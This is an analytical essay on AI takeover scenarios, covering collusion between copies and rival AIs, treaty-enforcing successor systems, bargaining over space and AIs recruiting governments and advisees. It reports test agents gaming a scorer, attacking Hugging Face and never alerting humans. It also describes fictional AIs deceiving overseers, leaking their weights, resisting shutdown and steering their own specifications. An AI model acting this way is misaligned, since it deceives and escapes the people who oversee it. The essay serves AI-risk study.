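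*N* also can't show which small factions matter. An AI with a thousandth of the world's computing power could change a game if it advised the president and told him what the largest faction was doing. Someone also has to decide which copies belong together before calculating *N*. If OpenAI's army is secretly two factions of 25 per cent each, *N* is about 5.9 instead of 3.4.

### A thousand agents that found each other

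In July 2026, real AI agents provided some evidence about how copies behave together. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

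*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. They looked for a general way to fool the automatic scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. This behaviour was misaligned because OpenAI had wanted them to solve the tasks by the permitted route, but it was nothing like a plan to take over the world.

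Counting by copy gives about 700 actors in the attack. About 95 per cent were copies of an internal research model and 5 per cent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, so counting by model gives an effective number of about 1.1 actors. Counting by faction reasonably gives one actor during the attack, because copies of both models were working on the same project.

In several ways, the agents did behave like a collective. They shared discoveries that were of no use in their own tasks. The investigators noticed no free-riding, and the agents seldom bargained over help. Agents that were about to stop running passed on their notes, and one left its work to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. A few agents took charge and assigned work to others. The investigators followed 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 of which had done work that could be traced to a single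 coordinator.

Some agents also risked their own tasks to learn something useful to the others, and one agent reasoned that it should "obey collective". This fits the footnote about Agent-4's copies, which accept their own shutdown for the good of the whole.

Several of the agents had to be persuaded to run risky experiments. One with a large budget left worried about ruining its chances, and agreed only after others had pressed it and it had decided that those chances were close to zero anyway. Another promised to run a risky experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours until a colleague told it to keep its word. The agent that had first suggested one type of risky experiment removed its own version shortly before finishing, because the experiment might have made it fail. Copies with no interests of their own wouldn't have needed persuading. These agents seemed to support the shared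 cause while still weighing the risks to themselves.

The agents also had trouble knowing what the others were doing. They developed rules about who owned a piece of work and who could veto an action, and sometimes followed them carefully. One agent waited for a missing colleague, announced a countdown and took over only when nobody objected, but another allowed about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. One agent suspected that somebody "reckless or malign" had changed its team's work. After another accidentally posted under a colleague's name, some agents began to sign their messages so the others could check who wrote them. The agents had these problems even though they had the same weights, while in the story Agent-5's shared memory prevents them.

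Wijk and colleagues urge caution about some of this. They spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the transcript reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it read, and may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was.

### The copies that took no part

About 500 of the 1,200 agents didn't join the attack, but most of them were probably absent rather than refusing. The investigators counted 533 agents as active on the message board during the attack, and more than 90 per cent of those joined in, so at most about 50 of them stayed out. Many of the other agents that didn't join had presumably stopped running by then.

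Tens of thousands of agents in the same test never found the message board. They also provide little evidence about dissent, but they are relevant to the argument about system prompts. The agents that looked for a way to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks, so an agent's circumstances helped determine whether it joined the faction, even though it had the same weights as thousands of others. Agents that did meet cooperated very readily, perhaps because of their training. According to one researcher, they had learned to collaborate in certain other settings, and they may have treated each other's requests as instructions.

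Agents rarely refused outright. The investigators describe one that decided not to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Others only set limits. One avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using its stolen access. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher, and the agent that had proposed the email obeyed.

None of the agents told a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to reach anybody and didn't look for one.

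This silence is some evidence about the risk of informers, but not enough to settle whether Agent-4 could keep its secret. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 0.25 per cent chance of reporting the others, there would have been only a 5 per cent chance that none did. The real rate was probably lower. A rate of one in 10,000 would easily fit the evidence, since it gives about an 89 per cent chance that all 1,200 kept quiet. At that rate, Agent-4's 300,000 copies would still include about 30 informers, who would also find it much easier to report a plot because they work with OpenBrain's staff every day.

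A game could include this risk without assigning a player to every copy. One person would play the AI, and each round the facilitator would roll dice to decide whether a copy stopped cooperating with the others. The odds would depend partly on the players on the human side, who could raise them by giving copies a safe way to report and a reason to believe that somebody would listen.

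## Deals and conflicts between different AI systems

Copies of one model may keep a common secret because they have the same weights and tend to make the same decisions. Different models need another reason to cooperate. In the attack on Hugging Face, copies of two OpenAI models worked together, but they had nothing to negotiate about because they shared the goal of finding out how the scorer worked. Scenario writers face a harder case with AIs from rival companies when each AI's goal is to control the world alone. People might benefit if such AIs fight or inform on each other, but having several AIs instead of one protects people much less if the AIs can make a deal.

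### What two AIs need for a deal

The AIs first have to make contact without their developers finding out, since a company is unlikely to let its most valuable model exchange private messages with a competitor's. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, one of the scenario's writers calls communication between AIs pivotal. In the scenario's race ending, the AIs think in "neuralese", an internal code that people can't read, and send it directly to each other. Such exchanges are easiest to imagine between copies of one model, because AIs from different companies would probably have different internal codes. Their first messages might have to be in English or a programming language, which a monitor could read.

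AI systems that make a deal need a reason to trust each other's promises. An AI that offers to share power after a takeover has a reason to break its word as soon as it is strong enough to rule alone. Two AIs plotting against people can't take each other to court, as human business partners can. They would have to inspect each other's workings, become so dependent on each other that neither would gain from betrayal, or find a third party to enforce the deal.

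Finally, both AIs have to gain from cooperating. In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen supposes that a fight between Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart would destroy both half the time, while Agent-5 would win 40 per cent of the time and the Chinese AI 10 per cent. They could instead agree to delete one of them at random, with an 80 per cent chance that Agent-5 survives and 20 per cent that the Chinese AI does. This deal, which Gatlen compares to Russian roulette, doubles each AI's chance of winning.

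Other odds would also be better for both than fighting, as long as Agent-5's chance of surviving is between 40 and 90 per cent, so the AIs have to agree on a division as well as on peace. Both can gain from a deal because it avoids the destruction a fight could cause. If a fight were certain to leave a winner, and Agent-5 would win 80 per cent of the time, no deal could benefit both AIs if they cared only about their average share, because whatever one gained over its chances in a fight, the other would lose.

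### Agent-5 and DeepCent-2

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, only the Chinese AI DeepCent-2 understands what Agent-5 is doing. By early 2028 it is slightly superhuman, and it recognises Agent-5's behaviour because it would do the same if it could. Instead of warning the Chinese government, which it could do, DeepCent-2 agrees with Agent-5 to support each other's interests against the humans, although their goals differ somewhat.

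Kokotajlo and colleagues don't describe how the AIs get in touch or what each one promises, but both have clear reasons to want a deal. DeepCent-2 is weaker and would probably get nothing if Agent-5 won alone. Agent-5 benefits from DeepCent-2's silence, because DeepCent-2 is the only observer that could explain Agent-5's plan to a government with nuclear weapons.

The AIs then use the rivalry between their countries to arm themselves. Agent-5 tells the American military that China is using DeepCent's models to build terrifying drones, robots and missiles, and offers weapons to counter them. In Beijing, the Chinese AIs make the same argument about America. Some generals on both sides would rather keep humans in control of weapons, but they give in because they fear the other country more than their own AI. By the end of the year, the new factories are producing a million robots a month.

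A genuine arms race would look much the same to the generals. Each country's spies would see real weapons on the other side, and each AI's warnings would turn out to be true.

In 2029, the two governments make peace. Their AIs propose that a single successor, Consensus-1, should replace them both and promote the success of America, China and everyone else. They design it together, and international monitors watch as America replaces its chips running Agent-5 with ones running Consensus-1. China does the same. But Consensus-1 has inherited the misaligned goals of both AIs, and a year later it kills nearly everyone. The monitors can confirm which AI is running on the chips, but they have no independent way to determine its goals.

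### A treaty that enforces itself

Kokotajlo and colleagues defend this kind of deal in Appendix P, on coordination between superintelligences. They reason that anyone who knows how to align a superintelligence with a specification can also align one with a treaty. Two rivals could therefore design a new AI that either pursues a compromise between their interests or always obeys the agreed terms, and let it replace them both. Nobody can do this today, but Kokotajlo and colleagues expect it to be easy once someone has solved alignment for superintelligences.

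The replacement itself is harder, because either side could cheat before it is complete. Suppose each country has 100 equally powerful data centres and both switch them to the new AI at the same pace. When 30 per cent have switched, a country that breaks the treaty has 70 data centres on its side. It has to fight the 30 at home that now enforce the treaty and all 100 in the other country, so it is outnumbered 130 to 70. When half have switched, it is outnumbered 150 to 50.

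Hidden data centres matter less than they would under an ordinary arms treaty. Both sides may well keep some, but once most of a country's own computers enforce the treaty, they will help look for its hidden data centres, which would be much harder for a foreign inspector to find.

The mechanism is weakest at the start. With only 5 per cent of the data centres switched, the odds are 105 to 95, so a surprise attack might still succeed. In the slowdown ending, the two countries deal with this risk by replacing their chips at the same rate, and they can replace the most important ones first.

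Kokotajlo and his co-authors claim that the process removes the need for trust or goodwill. That is largely true once Consensus-1 is running, but the rivals still need to trust its design. If Agent-5 hid a loophole in it, DeepCent-2 would hand over its computers to an enforcer that served Agent-5. Agent-5 has already deceived OpenBrain with a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts. DeepCent-2 is much better than OpenBrain's staff at checking such things, but less capable than Agent-5.

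### The same bargain with an aligned AI

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, one of the two AIs is aligned. By June 2028, OpenBrain has replaced Agent-4 with this aligned AI, Safer-4, which strongly suspects that China's DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned. American diplomats tell their Chinese counterparts about this suspicion and offer to prove it if China hands over DeepCent-2's weights. China suspects a trick and refuses.

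The Americans then offer tests that China can run on its own computers. The Chinese have older models build and run them, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans ask whether DeepCent-2 might have sabotaged the tests, since it has been running security at China's data centres for some time, and the discussion doesn't resolve the question.

A better lie detector wouldn't necessarily help. The AIs might be able to build one that works on people, and American officials could make their claims while connected to it. But China wouldn't trust an American machine, and DeepCent-2 could rig a Chinese one to make the Americans look like liars.

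In July, DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4. It admits it is misaligned, perhaps through hints in public writing that Safer-4 understands but that DeepCent-2 could deny to Beijing. It wants to gather power, computing resources and information, and to pursue research tasks forever. It doesn't care about China and is willing to betray it.

Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space because it and America are stronger, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 agrees to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in exchange for a few per cent more of those resources. The AIs write a decoy treaty that gives both countries nearly everything they want, and they design Consensus-1 to enforce the real treaty along with the decoy. Safer-4 reports all this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy.

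The Chinese leaders discover the betrayal around 2030, when their AI systems sabotage the government's response to pro-democracy protests. A bloodless, drone-assisted coup follows. Safer-4 has been honest with its own government throughout, but it has helped deceive China's. Its alignment protects other people only to the extent that those it answers to, or the Spec they wrote, care about them.

### Agent-4 merges with Deep-1

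The AI Futures Project's 2026 competing-AIs scenario describes a first meeting between two misaligned AIs in more detail. Kokotajlo says he hadn't carefully considered what two such AIs might do when they met until he read it.

Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers employed by DeepCent steal its weights. DeepCent gives the weights to its own AI, Deep-1, and tells it to learn what it can. Deep-1 starts a few copies of Agent-4, gets around DeepCent's monitoring and talks to them. The two AIs may understand each other better than most rival AIs would, because DeepCent built Deep-1 from a copy of Agent-2 stolen earlier.

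At this point, Deep-1 controls the computers and could delete the copies of Agent-4 at any time. Agent-4 is much more capable and knows research methods that Deep-1 wants. Each would take a risk by helping the other. Deep-1 would no longer need Agent-4 after learning everything from it, and Agent-4 might take over if Deep-1 gave it unrestricted access to the data centre.

They settle on something like a corporate merger. Hundreds of thousands of copies of both models work throughout DeepCent's operations as one interdependent organisation. Deep-1 becomes so much more capable that DeepCent renames it Deep-2.

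The scenario's main author argues in a commentary that each AI's best policy would be to cooperate while doing so benefits it and defect as soon as it can seize power alone. The merger works because neither AI is ever able to do so. Without the other, each would probably end up powerless compared with the United States.

The partnership survives an early test when American investigators conclude that Agent-4 is probably misaligned and DeepCent has to decide whether to keep using it. Deep-1 steers the Chinese experts towards doubting the American results. DeepCent still freezes its copies of Agent-4, partly because its own AI is now nearly as good, but Agent-4 has already secretly copied its weights to computers around the world.

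Deep-2 could have abandoned Agent-4 at that point, since it had already learned most of what Agent-4 could teach it. But it still wasn't strong enough to beat the United States, and Agent-4 was soon gaining influence over the countries that agreed to host it. The scenario depends on Deep-2 still needing Agent-4. If China had been far ahead of the United States, Deep-2 would have had much less reason to share anything.

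### An honest AI against two ruthless ones

Elara-3, the AI of the American company Elaris Labs, is aligned and opposes the two partners. It first meets Agent-4 when the president orders the two AIs to examine each other. To prevent collusion, officials isolate several copies of each AI from the rest and give them the other AI's records. Over a week, the AIs run hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise. Elara-3 becomes confident, correctly, that Agent-4 is working against its makers, but Agent-4's tampering and counter-accusations leave the human experts unsure.

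The scenario's main author concludes from this contest that each kind of AI has advantages. An aligned AI can tell the truth about itself, and true accounts hold up better under questioning than false ones. It can also win people's support if they work out which AIs to trust. This support matters a great deal in the scenario, because the president transfers most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, and Elara-3 eventually overtakes its opponents.

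A misaligned AI is freer to do harm than an aligned one. This especially helps it where attack is easier than defence. Biological weapons may be one such case, because releasing a virus could take much less work than protecting everyone from it. A misaligned AI can also act without permission. Agent-4 helps criminal gangs so that frightened governments will turn to it for protection. Elara-3 would probably never consider such a plan, and if it did, it would have to ask Elaris or the American government first.

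A misaligned AI can gain an advantage immediately by breaking the law, while an aligned one may need months to convince people and turn their support into better technology. The author thinks Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have succeeded with more time before Elara-3 overtook them. A government that takes a few months to decide which AI to trust could therefore lose much of the benefit of having an aligned one.

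### How the three AIs divide space

By December 2027, Agent-4 and Deep-2 have weapons but estimate their chance of taking over at only 10 per cent. Much of that chance depends on turning humans against each other. An Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further American AI progress could justify a nuclear response.

American leaders are tempted to ignore the threats. Elara-3 persuades them to look for a deal, because many of the threats come from two AIs that don't fear retaliation as people do. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone force and stops there. Agent-4 and Deep-2 conclude that they probably can't start the world war they need, and contact Elara-3 directly.

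They offer to leave Earth to Elara-3 if it shares the rest of the universe:

| AI | What gives it bargaining power | Its share of space |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-2 | Computing power, the trust of China's leaders and control over weapons | 50% |
| Agent-4 | Influence in its host countries, weapons and skill at hacking | 25% |
| Elara-3, for the United States and its allies | The most computing power and the narrow lead in AI | 25%, plus Earth |

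Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and a stronger country behind it. The misaligned AIs demand more than their strength justifies because they know that Elara-3 wants to prevent the deaths a war would cause and, like people, is reluctant to risk everything for a larger prize.

The AIs again design Consensus-1 to enforce both a public treaty and a secret bargain. Consensus-1 needs special chips, and making enough of them takes nearly a year. Until other safeguards are ready, the countries shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power, cut the fast connections between the remaining chips and try to keep hidden computing power below 5 per cent of the total. The United States also has to watch for new biological weapons. Elara-3 tells the White House about the whole deal, and officials accept it because they see no better option.

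The author could easily imagine the deal collapsing into a world war, but chose the version in which it holds, largely because that was easier to work out. The author also tried an ending without Consensus-1 and one in which Consensus-1 protected many countries' interests, but struggled to make either work. In the scenario, the AIs aren't entirely sure that Consensus-1 will honour their agreement until they receive their shares decades later.

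### Would Elara-3 accept a quarter?

Agent-4 and Deep-2 together get 75 per cent of space in exchange for giving up a 10 per cent chance of winning. If they care only about their expected share, they should have accepted anything above 10 per cent. Whether Elara-3 should have offered 75 per cent depends on its side's attitude to risk and war.

Suppose the human side values a share *x* of space at *x*^*a*, where *a* measures how much it cares about getting more. If *a* is 1, a quarter of space is worth a quarter as much as all of it. If *a* is 0.5, a quarter is worth half as much as all of it, because each additional bit of space adds less value than the one before. The smaller *a* is, the less willing the human side is to gamble.

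If the human side fought, it would keep everything with probability 0.9 and lose everything otherwise. Ignoring the costs of war, fighting is worth 0.9, and accepting a quarter is worth 0.25^*a*. The deal is better only if

0.25^*a* > 0.9, or *a* < ln 0.9 / ln 0.25 ≈ 0.08.

A human side that cautious would consider a quarter of space at least 90 per cent as good as all of it. If war also halves the value of winning, fighting is worth only 0.45, and the deal is better when *a* is below about 0.58. The smallest share that the human side should accept varies enormously:

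| *a* | Smallest acceptable share if war costs nothing | If war halves the value of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 66% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 35% | Less than 0.1% |

These values of *a* are illustrative, not estimates of what people want. They show how much the bargain depends on an aversion to risk and war, which Agent-4 and Deep-2 exploit. With *a* at 0.25 and a damaging war, the two AIs could have asked for 96 per cent.

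The formula also leaves out Earth, which the human side keeps under the deal and could lose in a war. If people put a fraction *e* of all value on Earth and value space in proportion to how much of it they get, the deal is worth *e* + 0.25(1 − *e*). If war does not reduce the value of winning, this is more than war's expected value of 0.9 when *e* is above about 0.87. If war halves the value of winning, *e* only has to be above about 0.27. Many people would probably put *e* higher than that, since everyone they know lives on Earth. The deal therefore looks much less foolish than it does from the division of space alone, at least to people alive at the time.

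The 10 per cent is also the misaligned AIs' own estimate, and they would want Elara-3 to believe a higher one. If *a* is 0.5 and war would do no damage, the human side should accept a quarter of space only if it thinks it has at least an even chance of losing. One of the AI Futures Project's readers pointed out in response to the scenario that the AIs would have to prove their strength to Elara-3 while keeping their weapons secret. Showing it a virus, for example, might let it start work on a vaccine. They could reveal one weapon and hint at others, but Elara-3 would then have to judge whether the others existed.

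### A game with two AI players

In a written scenario, one author decides what both AIs offer and whether they accept. A game can give the two parts to different people, so neither knows in advance what the other will accept. For example, a game like the one Adler describes in *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk* could add a second AI, under Chinese control, with its own player.

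A foreign AI could either threaten Adler's self-preserving character or help it survive. For example, the Chinese AI might offer to keep a copy of Adler's character running if the Americans shut it down. The Americans could match that offer only if they were willing to keep an AI they distrusted.

The organisers of such a game have to decide whether the AIs can talk privately. If the two AI players can pass notes, the organisers have assumed that contact is easy, and the humans may lose their best chance to prevent a deal. It would be fairer to make the AIs look for a channel and give the human players a chance to discover it.

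Human players may also cooperate too readily. People who make an agreement in person usually feel some obligation to keep it, and they may want to stay on good terms after the game. Misaligned AIs might have no such feelings. But players can't read each other's minds or design a Consensus-1 in half an hour, so a game may leave out methods that would make it easier for AIs to cooperate.

Kokotajlo found the 2026 scenario's sudden upheaval and grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he takes them seriously because similar events happen quite often in the project's tabletop exercises. Players know the exercise lasts only an afternoon, so they may be more eager than real governments to end a crisis with a treaty.

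### Why the AIs might fail to agree

Gatlen thinks Agent-5 and the Chinese AI would have good reasons to cooperate but doubts that they could. The Chinese AI, the weaker of the two, would have trouble telling an honest design for their successor from a rigged one. Economists call this a lemon problem, after the used-car buyer who can't tell good cars from bad and so won't pay a good car's price. The Chinese AI might demand so much compensation for the risk that Agent-5 would refuse.

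On Gatlen's own odds, a deal seems possible even with a lot of distrust. The Chinese AI has a 10 per cent chance of winning a fight. If it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the design is rigged and will leave it with nothing, it should still accept a promise of more than 25 per cent of the resources (0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1). An honest Agent-5 could promise up to 60 per cent and do no worse than by fighting, from which it expects only 40 per cent. A deal is therefore possible unless the Chinese AI thinks the chance of a trick is above five in six. But a very generous offer would be suspicious, since an AI that planned to cheat could promise anything.

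Combining two AIs' goals in one successor may also take too long. Gatlen estimates a 90 per cent chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its own values accurately, though this estimate is based on intuition rather than calculation. During that time, the humans might become suspicious or another company might build something better.

This objection is strongest against the race ending, in which Consensus-1 inherits both parents' values. The other two versions of Consensus-1 only have to enforce a treaty. "Deep-2 controls half of space" is probably much easier to write into an AI's goals than everything Deep-2 cares about. The AIs would still have to be sure the new AI had really adopted the treaty, which is the same alignment problem human developers face.

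Human governments could also refuse. The reader who asked how the AIs could prove their strength to Elara-3 also asked why other countries would sign the 2026 scenario's treaty. Those countries don't know about Consensus-1, and they can see the United States giving up its advantage for no obvious reason. The author replied that their governments misunderstand how much the treaty covers, are much less intelligent than the AIs advising them, and have few alternatives to war. This is believable for a government that already depends on Agent-4's advice, but less so for one that doesn't.

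An aligned AI could also expose the plot. When Deep-2 proposes to Elara-3 that they divide the universe, Elara-3 tells the White House. The Americans could then have warned the Chinese leaders that their AI was betraying them. In the slowdown ending, China wouldn't believe a similar warning, so the misaligned AI can risk making the offer. An aligned AI would be much more dangerous to misaligned ones if the two governments had already agreed on a test that both trusted.

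More companies would increase the chance that at least one AI is aligned. If each company had a 20 per cent chance of building an aligned AI and these chances were independent, the probability of at least one aligned AI would be 36 per cent with two companies and 59 per cent with four. But the probability of at least one misaligned AI would also rise, from 96 to more than 99 per cent. The chances probably aren't independent, because competing companies hire each other's researchers and use similar training methods. If those methods have a common flaw, all four AIs could be misaligned, and none would have a reason to warn anybody unless it expected to lose out in the deal.

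## How the AI gains human allies

A misaligned AI starts out with no factories or soldiers, so it needs help from people who have them. Agent-4 and Deep-2 could bargain for most of space only because governments had given them computers and control over weapons. An AI can ally openly with a government, become an adviser whom officials trust, or back one group of people against another. Unlike a government that knowingly takes the risk of sheltering a fugitive AI, an official with an AI adviser may never find out whose interests the adviser serves.

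### The conquistador analogy

In *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, a small group of American officials plans in August 2027 for the possibility that an AI goes rogue. Defence officials fear that it will escape and ally with a foreign adversary in return for protection, and aren't especially worried about what it could do alone. *AI 2027* compares this to Hernán Cortés, who escaped from the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, allied with Tlaxcala and other rival cities, and destroyed the capital with an army of mostly local people. Nobody in the story knows how to prevent such an alliance. The officials and OpenBrain settle for an emergency system to shut down suspicious data centres, which wouldn't stop a copy already running abroad.

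Kokotajlo had worked out the analogy five years earlier in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), in response to the claim that an AI could take over the world only if it had more power than everyone else combined. Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque around the Indian Ocean each defeated much larger powers within a few years. Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlán and ruled Mexico two years later. He knew very little about the country when he arrived, and he also had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him.

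Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors won because they had better technology and were better at strategy and diplomacy, probably because their countrymen had carried out similar conquests before. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico without him. If he is right, an AI might need only a moderate advantage in technology and cunning to take power. People with AI advisers would fight people without them, and by the end the advisers would be ruling through the humans who obeyed them. Kokotajlo warned that he was not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

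The main objection, raised by one critic, was that smallpox and other epidemics had destroyed the American empires, so the Europeans' weapons and cunning explained little. Kokotajlo replied that disease hadn't helped Afonso, and that the conquistadors would have been vastly outnumbered even if 90 per cent of the population had died. The two disagreed about how much power a society loses when most of its people die. Suppose an invader is outnumbered 10,000 to one. If the defenders lose 90 per cent of their power in an epidemic, the odds are still 1,000 to one. If the epidemic also wrecks their chain of command and they lose 99.9 per cent, the odds are only ten to one, and the invader's victory is much less surprising.

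Other readers thought Kokotajlo had underrated technology, especially horses, since even European armies took centuries to learn how to stop a cavalry charge. He added a caveat that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew it after reading three history books. In a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion hadn't changed.

The dispute matters less for what the officials in *AI 2027* fear. Kokotajlo believes that the Tlaxcalans joined Cortés before smallpox reached the Aztecs, because they hated Tenochtitlán. One reader added the example of Robert Clive, who won the battle of Plassey for the East India Company in 1757 after getting the enemy's commander to change sides. An AI could look for similar openings, such as a government with a stronger enemy or a general with a grudge. But a government that hosts an AI can at first cut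 its power, which the Tlaxcalans couldn't do to Cortés, so the AI has to make itself indispensable before its host wants to switch it off.

### Agent-4's offer to governments

The 2026 competing-AIs scenario from the AI Futures Project describes such an alliance in detail. By November 2027, the United States has shut Agent-4 down and China has frozen its copies. Agent-4 survives on a few cryptocurrency farms and regional cloud services. It could still try to take over the world or bargain for a share of the future. Friendly governments would help with both, because they have data centres, infrastructure and weapons, and their leaders are easy to manipulate.

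On 5 November, Agent-4 leaks its weights on so many websites that nobody can remove them all. It then writes to leaders in several dozen countries, claiming that the United States shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance. It says they are right not to trust it completely, but should trust the Americans even less. It warns that within a year the United States will have a superintelligence and be able to dominate everyone. Agent-4 offers to help them catch up for now and pressure Washington to stop, and says they can watch everything it does and switch it off whenever they like. It also tells the more corruptible leaders that it could be useful to them personally.

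The offer is persuasive because much of what Agent-4 tells the leaders is true. The United States is racing towards superintelligence, and most countries have no comparable AI of their own. But Agent-4 lies about its goals, which the leaders can't check.

Washington responds by threatening to expel the diplomats of any country that hosts Agent-4 and to restrict trade with that country. It also sets aside 15 per cent of American AI computing power for countries that let American inspectors search their large data centres for Agent-4. Those countries get access to the best version of Elara-3, the aligned American AI, and may inspect American data centres in return. The closest allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, also get votes on the most important decisions of the committee that oversees American AI.

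More than a dozen countries refuse the American offer, among them Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan. If they accepted, they would still depend on the United States, and Washington doesn't promise them access to later models. In *AI 2027*, American companies have 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If the same is true here, the American fund amounts to about 10 per cent of the world total, and 30 countries sharing it equally would get about a third of 1 per cent each. A country that hosts Agent-4 gets a system it can run on its own computers.

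Hosting can make sense for each country even if it is bad for all of them. Suppose a country gains 5 by hosting, and each host adds one percentage point to the risk of a disaster in which every country would lose 100. The risk a host adds reduces its own expected gain by 1, so hosting leaves it 4 better off whatever the others do. But if twelve countries host, each gains 5 and loses 12. The American gifts and sanctions together have to be worth more than 4 to change a country's mind.

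The hosts begin cautiously, using Agent-4 only for unimportant tasks. As crime and the fear of war grow, partly through Agent-4's own efforts, many hosts let it aim their drones and missiles. It hacks into the other hosts' weapons but never gets into any country's nuclear command system. Participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted China's help against rogue AI agents, but a government whose missiles depended on the AI would find it hard to help.

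It is unclear whether so many governments would defy the United States. In one AI Futures tabletop exercise, an American government proposed an international pause, and China couldn't get even Brazil, an economic partner, to support its counterproposal, because Brazil was afraid to oppose the Americans. However, China had no powerful AI to offer Brazil, and one game is weak evidence in any case. One of the AI Futures Project's readers thought the scenario gave Washington and the public too much credit, and expected the evidence against Agent-4 to make headlines for a day and then disappear from the news. In that case the sanctions and the fund might arrive too late, and Agent-4 would recruit hosts more easily.

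### The adviser that everyone uses

In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 gains influence by being useful, so it never has to propose an alliance. It starts inside OpenBrain, where it can read the company's messages and emails. It knows what evidence would make the Oversight Committee stop the project, and makes sure none appears. It also produces evidence that will make the committee trust it more. This is fairly easy because the committee has already decided to go ahead, nothing has visibly gone wrong since, and China is only a few months behind.

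In AI 2027, leading members of Congress, cabinet officials and military commanders get direct access to Agent-5 in December 2027. Most of them talk to it for hours every day, and those who refuse lose out to rivals who use it. As an illustration, if 20 per cent of officials refuse at first and they are half as likely as the others to keep their posts in each reshuffle, their share falls to 11 per cent after one reshuffle and 6 per cent after two, assuming replacements refuse at the same rate as the officials who remain. Agent-5 therefore doesn't have to win over its strongest opponents.

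The AI gets its way partly by trading favours. It might tell an official that a certain senator cares about a project and might support his plans if he worked with her. It can also advise the senator, and so prepare both sides of the deal. It also plays down arguments for anything that would harm its interests, which is hard to prove because every adviser has to leave some arguments out.

In an appendix on persuasion, Kokotajlo and colleagues say they deliberately kept Agent-5's methods ordinary. They mention the AI box experiment, in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into letting it out. The person playing the AI sometimes wins, although the other only has to keep saying no. But they aren't sure that even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into betraying their country. They think the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were no better at politics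 than a typical corporate lobbyist.

This may be true of Agent-5's charm, but the plot depends much more on advantages that no lobbyist has. Agent-5 can read the government's secret files, advise both sides of a quarrel and give better advice than anyone else on almost every subject.

Advisers also affect the quality of a government's decisions. In the 2026 scenario, the American government makes better decisions once it consults Elara-3, while governments that consult Agent-4 or Deep-2 make worse ones. A government with a bad adviser may therefore become less able to notice that the advice is bad.

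### Advice on how to write the rules

A participant in the 2026 AI Futures session that used OpenAI's model specification came away thinking that an AI can effectively take over by persuasion early in the game, and that it needs to be very good at this but not superhuman. In the participant's view, past a certain level of ability, everyone who matters needs an AI adviser to keep up, and the AIs can use any conflict between people for their own ends.

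The same participant wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in these exercises. That doubt is reasonable, because the person playing a president has no staff to check the AI's claims and no career to lose. The player also has only a few minutes to decide, which makes good advice from an AI very tempting.

This participant thought persuasion could make even an obedient AI dangerous. For example, a misaligned AI might accept correction from its developers and follow its specification, which allows it to advise the people who write the next version. If it gives sensible arguments for slightly more freedom for itself and they agree, the developers train the next model on the new text, and that model advises them on the following version. The rules would come to reflect the AI's values even though it always obeyed them. The participant therefore thought it might be important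 to train AIs to avoid undue influence on their users, but knew of no good tests for persuasion or power-seeking because realistic test situations are hard to build.

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* has safeguards against people secretly changing an AI's goals. The full Oversight Committee of 10 to 20 members must approve any change to the Spec. AIs may not help with unapproved attempts to change future AIs' goals, and every committee member can read the others' conversations with the AI. These rules don't stop a change that the AI has persuaded the committee to approve.

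Suppose each member of a ten-person committee has a 30 per cent chance of accepting a harmful change. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten accept it is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If they all follow the same AI's advice, the chance could be as high as 30 per cent. The committee therefore protects against a persuasive AI only if some members get advice elsewhere.

### A struggle inside the company

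An AI can also gain allies when people fight over who controls it. In the same session, during a power struggle at an American AI company, whoever held the computers could rewrite the AI's system prompt in minutes, but changing its goals would have required new training.

A company's legal owner could lose control of its AI to whoever was in the server room. A specification can tell the AI to obey the board, but a copy of the AI that sees only text can't easily tell whether an order came from the board. The company would need a way to prove who had given an order, such as digital signatures that several people had to approve.

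In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, some of OpenBrain's leaders and the officials who oversee them are tempted to seize power. A few executives and security staff could secretly make the AIs loyal to themselves. The AIs would appear to serve the company and the government until they were running everything, including the army's robots. If the Spec already required the AIs to obey the chief executive, he could order them to make the next generation loyal to him. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that this probably wouldn't be illegal.

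Fear of rivals makes the temptation stronger. An executive worries that the president will claim the AIs for himself, and the president worries that an unelected executive already controls them, so each can justify acting first. Nobody in the story does, partly because the plotters don't trust their allies or the AIs, and partly because OpenBrain's new models reason in readable English, which makes secret loyalties easier to detect.

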